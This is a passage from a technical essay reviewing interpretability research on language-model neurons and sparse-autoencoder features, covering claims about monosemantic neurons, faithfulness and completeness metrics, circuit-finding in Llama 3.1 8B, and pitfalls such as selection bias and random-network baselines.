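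One neuron in a large language model shows how hard such ratings would be. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both. Someone rating the raw text would have called the three kinds of input unrelated.

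Architecture also affects how many neurons can be interpreted. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to him. He says that with later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easily interpretable. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions had broader meanings. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. The smaller versions should have been much harder to interpret if a shortage of neurons forced a network to mix unrelated things, but they were not.

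This is good evidence that the muddle in InceptionV1's last layer came from its design rather than a lack of capacity. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more concepts than an image classifier. Under either explanation, a neuron with several offshoots is ambiguous, because an observer can't tell from its activation alone whether the text said, for example, "diy" or "do it yourself".

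### Ninety per cent of what?

Counting poles can give a higher success rate than counting neurons. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, the share of neurons with a clear job on both sides could be as high as 90%, if the unclear poles come in pairs, or as low as 80%, if they are all in different neurons. A neuron with two clear poles may also have two unrelated jobs, one for positive and one for negative activations. The distinction between poles and neurons hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, because its nonlinearity never outputs a value below about −0.17.

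Cammarata acknowledges in a note that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range the audit goes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. He argues that weak activations mostly add related things like these. Counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples are small.

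The tools can also make a neuron look less consistent than it is. In many of the cases where the *Titanic* neuron seemed to be responding to something unrelated, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

Cammarata also says he would have preferred to give no overall score, and included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number. That warning is fair, but most people have repeated the number.

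### Objections and answers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata counts a neuron with two or three related meanings, such as the "do it yourself" neuron, as one neuron with grouped meanings, whereas a stricter judge would count the meanings separately. This choice could change the percentage a great deal.

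Cammarata concedes part of this point in the essay's note on the 90%, saying that the share depends on what one views as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. Cammarata replies that little in interpretability depends on that choice, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but for someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm, exactly what sets it off matters a lot.

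*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, tries to rely less on judgments about what counts as one concept. It sorts each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other parts of the network drive the neuron and which parts use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

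They also tested whether descriptions written by AI agents predict neuron activity, which is closer to what the 2023 test measured. A model that read a neuron's description was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. When a model simulated the neuron's activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, but this result covers only the high end of the activation range.

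Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. If a neuron responds to the *Titanic*, passages about the *Titanic* are much easier to tell from random passages than from passages about the *Lusitania*. And if a neuron rarely fires, even a 5% error rate could make most predicted firings false alarms, as with the "buffet" neuron.

Another difficulty is specific to mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, or "experts". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post by inneratom-ai, points out that an expert's neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens for them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This check has not yet been run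 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. No labelling study has yet tested the 90% figure directly.

Nanda also worries that, even if every percentage were right, it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might take on a sinister role when it fires together with one that represents socks. A list of each neuron's main function would not reveal this role, because it depends on the combination.

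The unexplained remainder could matter too. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% not yet understood would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. If 97% of poles are understood and some behaviour depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are understood is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

provided that the gaps fall at random. Cammarata expects the gaps to close faster than such a calculation suggests, because every explained neuron constrains the explanations of the neurons around it, as in a crossword. The comparison works in his favour only if the early answers are correct, since a wrong word in a crossword also misleads the solver about its neighbours.

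Others are more sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a person can know the main job of most parts in a machine and still understand very little of how the machine works. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's workings researchers understand.

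### What a neuron adds

Most of these counts concern what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what the neuron then contributes. Whatever made an MLP neuron fire, it can only add a multiple of its fixed list of outgoing weights, *v*, to the model's internal state. The multiple is negative if the activation is negative. A neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs may therefore be doing the same thing both times.

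One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates, produced with the method of Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activations are negative in both cases, so a list of its highest activations would leave them out.

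A neuron could still contribute two unrelated concepts at once if *v* itself contained both. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The low figure is encouraging, but it is a share of cases, not neurons, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose 90 neurons have a single contribution and supply 100 cases each, while ten mixed neurons supply nine cases each. Only about 1% of the cases would involve a mixed contribution, even though 10% of the neurons are mixed.

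The result also doesn't show that a neuron's activation is easy to interpret. Someone who saw the "John" neuron fire would know what it was about to add, but not whether the conversation was about hacking or the Bible. For monitoring a model, the topic may be more important. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

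Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a search for the single neuron that stores a fact would usually fail. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each one may still be interpretable.

### Pushing every neuron

The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) tests all 442,368 MLP neurons in a model. The total matches Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons each. For each neuron, the model was asked "Who are you?" once with the neuron's activation pushed up and once with it pushed down. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) claimed to come from someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 (4.0%) were off topic.

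These counts imply that between 17,110 and 34,220 single neurons, or 3.9% to 7.7% of the total, can change who the model says it is. The lower figure assumes that every such neuron does so in both directions, and the higher figure assumes that none does. More than nine in ten neurons can't change the model's answer, at least with this question and this size of push.

A selected list can't provide this baseline. Suppose a researcher ranks neurons by how well they distinguish personality traits, pushes the top 50 in both directions, and gets four replies in which the model claims to be a pirate, a queen or some other character. Pushing 50 random neurons would produce about four such replies on average, and eight or more about 4% of the time, so the researcher would need considerably more than four to show that the ranking works.

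Because the sweep covers every layer completely, it also shows what share of each layer's neurons produces personas. A shortlist would make this share hard to judge, since a layer can have many neurons on the list either because many of its neurons are effective or because the ranking favours that layer. The library also covers several other models, using the same procedure. One of them, called talkie, normally answers as a person of its time, so a reply with an ordinary human identity is the default for talkie but could count as a persona in another model.

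A full sweep of neurons still tests behaviour with only one question, and a neuron that changes how the model gives medical advice might have no effect on how it introduces itself. Pushing neurons one at a time can also miss effects that need several neurons together, like the factual errors in Shone and Dunlap's study.

A persona reply also doesn't reveal what the neuron normally does. An artificial push can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, because the neuron's fixed *v* is added whether or not anything in the conversation would activate the neuron. A neuron that makes the model claim to be a queen might ordinarily respond to chess, playing cards or bees. To find out which, a researcher would have to look at the inputs that activate it, including those that activate it only weakly.

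## How much of the work do the selected neurons do?

Even if many of a network's neurons are hard to explain, a few well-understood ones might account for most of what the network does. To check this, researchers can test how well an observer can identify a concept from the selected neurons alone. They can also compare what the network does when only those neurons work normally with what it does when only the other neurons do.

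### How many neurons does it take to read a concept?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most *k* neurons, to test how many neurons are needed to read a property of the text. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, they reduced *k* in steps from 256 to 1 and scored every probe on held-out text. One neuron is enough to read the property if the score is still high at *k* = 1, whereas a steady fall in the score as *k* shrinks means the information is spread across neurons.

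One neuron was often enough to detect properties of a whole passage, such as whether it was in French, in a particular programming language, or from a US patent. One neuron in Pythia 1B responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use it.

Word pairs such as "social security" were harder. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fired on the pair but not when either word appeared in a different pair, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But in a wider collection of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron fired on different unrelated phrases.

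At the other extreme, probes for false factual statements kept improving with more neurons, up to about 1,024, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The team suspects that even these probes detected something like how unexpected the ending was, rather than falsehood.

A concept can need several neurons without being in superposition. The team found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for a person's gender, and for particular sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" could therefore do badly with one neuron and well with three, even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

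The curve of accuracy against *k* is also a poor measure of what the selected neurons leave out. Suppose 50 neurons fire on French text and on nothing else. A probe using one of them is perfectly accurate, and adding the other 49 can't improve it, so the curve is flat. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has only one French neuron, but removing it would leave 49 others. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss duplicates, and suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and searching again.

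Even when a single neuron is enough to read a concept, it may contribute only a little to the model's predictions. Ablating a French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, ablating one raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### Keep the set, then remove it

To measure how much of a behaviour depends on a set of neurons, researchers choose a number *m* that describes the behaviour. For a sentence that begins "The parents", *m* could be the model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is". They then measure *m* in four conditions:

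- *m*(all): every neuron works normally.
- *m*(none): every neuron is ablated.
- *m*(set): only the selected neurons work normally.
- *m*(rest): only the selected neurons are ablated.

Two ratios summarize the results:

faithfulness = [*m*(set) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]  
completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the selected neurons are working, so the ideal is 1. Completeness is the share that remains without them. Despite the name, the ideal is 0, because if the selected set is complete, the other neurons can't produce the behaviour.

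A set can do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose two groups of neurons, A and B, both detect that "parents" is plural. Group A contributes 5 to a later layer and group B contributes 4.5, but the later layer passes on at most 5 in total. The logit difference is then

*m* = 1 + min(*A* + *B*, 5)

| Working normally | A | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
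| Only group A | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Only group B | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Group A has a faithfulness of (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, so it looks like a full explanation of the behaviour. But its completeness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9, because group B alone can produce 90% of the effect, so switching off group A would not stop the behaviour.

If the contributions of neurons added up, faithfulness and completeness would always sum to 1, so measuring one would give the other. Here they sum to 1.9, which shows that the two groups of neurons duplicate each other's contributions. A sum well below 1 would mean that the behaviour depends on the two groups acting together, for example because it requires one neuron from each group to fire.

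The same set of neurons can also score very differently on a narrow task and a broad one. In the ski-resort experiment by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, the 20 most important neurons have a faithfulness of about 0.88 for recognizing ski resorts but only about 0.03 for telling all 365 classes apart, assuming that deleting the whole layer would reduce the network to guessing.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

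*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a small set of ordinary neurons can account for a behaviour as well as a small set of sparse-autoencoder features. Many researchers had assumed that it couldn't. The paper applies both measures to Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons.

They used four standard tasks in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb:

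| Beginning of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each task, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to measure faithfulness and completeness. The two sentences in a pair differed only in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural.

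Part of the earlier pessimism came from what researchers counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs. Each output is a sum of the activations of all the layer's neurons, multiplied by their outgoing weights, so it mixes neurons together much like the rotated axes in *Network Dissection*. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, they needed sets about 100 times smaller.

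The other improvement was in how they ranked the neurons. They began with integrated gradients, using the slope of *m* and the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences:

score = (activation on "parents" − activation on "parent") × average slope

With this ranking, the sets of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than the sets of sparse-autoencoder features. The team then switched to RelP, which still uses the change in activation but calculates the slope differently. For each sentence, RelP freezes the parts of the model that make the slope unreliable, such as the pattern of attention between words and the divisor in each normalization step. RelP then needs only one backward pass, while the team used ten for integrated gradients.

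RelP also corrects for double counting in neurons that multiply two weighted sums. If the sums are 3 and 4, the product is 12. Multiplying each sum by its slope gives 12 for both (3 × 4 and 4 × 3), or 24 in total, so RelP halves each result. The team used the frozen model only for ranking and ran all the tests on the original.

With the new ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. That is at most about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, because the team counted a neuron separately at each word position. Reaching the same level took about as many sparse-autoencoder features. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons also came close to autoencoder features, and using autoencoders with more features didn't noticeably reduce the number needed.

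Completeness was also nearly perfect, so a hidden group of neurons can't have produced most of the behavior, as one could have with group A above. The team also tested the neurons on new sentence pairs, though these followed the same templates as the originals.

Still, "200 neurons" describes a narrower achievement than it may seem to. The attention layers worked normally throughout, so the neurons did not have to carry information from one word to another. The ablated neurons also kept their average activations. The selected neurons therefore had to supply only what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one, while the rest of the network went on supplying everything that such sentences have in common. (In a version of the test without paired sentences, setting the ablated neurons to zero gave similar overall results.)

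Averaging can also hide errors. If the full model has a logit difference of 6 on each of two sentences, and the selected neurons produce 10 on one and 2 on the other, both averages are 6. Faithfulness is then exactly 1, even though the selected neurons don't match the full model on either sentence. Reporting the average distance between each sentence's faithfulness and 1 would reveal these errors.

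### A different set for every task

A list of the most active neurons would be quite different from these 200. A neuron whose activation stays at 8 for both "parent" and "parents" scores zero here, while one whose activation moves from −1 to 1 can rank near the top if the verb is sensitive to it.

Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They had no paired sentences for this task, so they scored each neuron using its whole activation instead of the change in activation between paired sentences. Twelve neurons then appeared among the selected neurons in every dataset and at many word positions. They were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task, so the team removed them by hand.

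For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer in a sensible way for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

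This is good evidence that those neurons do what their labels suggest, but the 23 are only 9% of the neurons the method selected for this question. The near-perfect scores on the verb tasks don't apply to this hand-picked group, whose faithfulness and completeness would have to be measured separately. The team also notes that a reasonably comprehensive set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

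A small set of neurons doesn't guarantee clear labels either. One neuron that helped with the sentence about secretaries fires on plural nouns in several languages, according to the team's reading of its examples. Its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", which doesn't mention plurals.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 99.96% of neurons hardly matter. Suppose a model performs 10,000 tasks and each depends on a random 200 of its 460,000 neurons. The share of neurons that at least one task needs is

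1 − (1 − 200/460,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Real tasks share neurons, so the true fraction of neurons needed would be lower, but the example shows how each task can depend on a tiny set of neurons even when almost every neuron is needed for some task. To measure how much these sets overlap, a researcher would have to trace a wider range of tasks than four closely related kinds of subject–verb agreement.

### Do learned features escape the problem?

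A sparse autoencoder tries to replace a layer's activations with units that are easier to interpret. Given a list of activations *x*, it calculates the strength *f*ᵢ of each feature and rebuilds the list as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction across all the activations, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original while keeping most of the strengths at zero. An autoencoder might have 65,000 features, but only about 100 are active on any one token. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and methods that learn one are called dictionary learning.

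If the network stores features in superposition, the autoencoder's learned directions may separate features that individual neurons mix together. But the autoencoder never reconstructs the layer's activity exactly, so its features leave some of that activity out. In the tests by Arora and colleagues, the selected set could include this reconstruction error as if it were another feature, so some of an autoencoder's faithfulness could come from activity that none of its features describes.

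Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to compare neurons with learned directions in two image networks in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. This should be easy if the unit responds to one clear visual pattern. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the attention checks.

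| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2. ResNet-50, with similar kinds of object in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3. VGG-16, with similar kinds of object in both groups | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If all nine strongly activating images show fish and all the others show monkeys, a participant can choose the new fish without knowing what the unit detects. The second and third experiments reduced this problem by using contrasting images from the same or related categories, and the advantage of learned directions in ResNet-50 grew.

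The gap in recognition is larger than the gap in scores, because half of all guesses are right. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, 85.1% correct means they recognised it in about 70% of trials, and 76.2% means about 52%. The advantage was greater in deeper layers.

The selection method favored the learned directions, though. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They didn't test the other nine. A direction that dominates a neuron's top images is more likely than most to have an obvious theme, while the neuron itself had to represent everything that activated it.

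Participants probably also saw many of the 300 images that the team had used to learn the direction, which would give the direction an advantage similar to that in circular analysis. Because participants judged only strongly activating images, the experiment can't show whether learned directions are clearer than neurons when activations are weak. The result also may not apply to sparse autoencoders, because the team used a different kind of dictionary learning, non-negative matrix factorization.

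People found the two networks about equally interpretable when they judged neurons, but found ResNet-50 clearly more interpretable when they judged learned directions. A ranking of networks by how interpretable their neurons are may therefore reflect the choice of unit as much as differences between the networks.

### Separating concepts by activation

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared whole ranges of activation instead of top examples. For each unit, they took its activations on texts about each of *k* concepts and measured how well the *k* distributions separate:

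score = √{[*H*(average distribution) − average *H*(each distribution)] / log₂ *k*}

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a unit's activations look the same for every concept, averaging the distributions changes nothing and the score is 0. If they never overlap, the score is 1. The team averaged the scores over all the units in a layer. For Gemma-2-2B, the results included:

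| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

These averages cover whole layers, not just the best features. But the scoring favours the autoencoders, because any unit active for only one concept gets a score of 1, and rarely active units will often meet that condition by chance. For example, a feature that fires on a single news article scores 1, since one article has one topic. If 45% of the smaller autoencoder's features were active for only one news topic, and the rest separated the topics no better than the model's own units, the average would still rise from 0.37 to 0.65.

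A practical test gives firmer support. The team tried to remove one concept from the model while keeping the others, using a method that dampens an activation more strongly the more typical it is of the unwanted concept. The method was more selective with autoencoder features than with the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the team instead set the most relevant features or units to zero, the features did better in only 19 of 40. The advantage therefore depends on how the features are used, and many of them still respond to more than one concept.

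This result doesn't contradict the finding that neurons can match autoencoders, because the "model's own units" in this study are elements of the state passed between layers, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, not MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which encourages it to have a separate meaning, but nothing in a model's design does this for the elements of that state. A comparison with MLP activations might have produced a much smaller gap.

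### Features of an untrained network

A good score for a feature may also be weaker evidence about the network than it seems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The features couldn't reflect anything these models had learned, because they had learned nothing.

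For each autoencoder, the team drew 100 features at random and had a language model describe each one from the examples that activated it most. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores on this test largely overlapped between the trained and random versions. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too. The scores differed more clearly between trained and random versions in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

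A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on "boat" and little else, and the description "the word 'boat'" will be accurate. To remove this regularity, the team gave a trained model new random numbers in place of each token, even when a token was repeated, and scores fell almost to chance.

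To tell trained models from random ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as we would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

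Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder's features reflect something the model has learned, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The same caution applies to scores for neurons, since an untrained neuron can also respond consistently to one word. The direct way to check is to run the whole labelling procedure on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained version does.

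### Picking the best features

Researchers often present learned features through a few striking examples, which repeats the selection error that affects neurons. The error may be worse for features because there are more candidates. If no candidate had a real preference, the top score among a million features would be about 4.86 standard errors above the mean, compared with 3.85 among 10,000 neurons. Randomly drawn features from an untrained network can score as well as those from a trained one, so the 20 best features from an untrained network would probably look impressive.

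Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder has. Suppose a version with 16,000 features has 100 clear ones and a version with 65,000 has 200. The larger version has twice as many clear features, but they make up only 0.3% of the total, down from 0.6%. A gallery of the best 50 would look at least as good for the larger version, even though a randomly chosen feature from that version is less likely to be clear.

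Even a random sample of features gives only part of the answer, because it counts a feature that matters in every sentence the same as one that never affects the output. It also omits the leftover error. Measuring faithfulness with that error excluded, and completeness on the same task, would show how much of the behaviour the named features account for.
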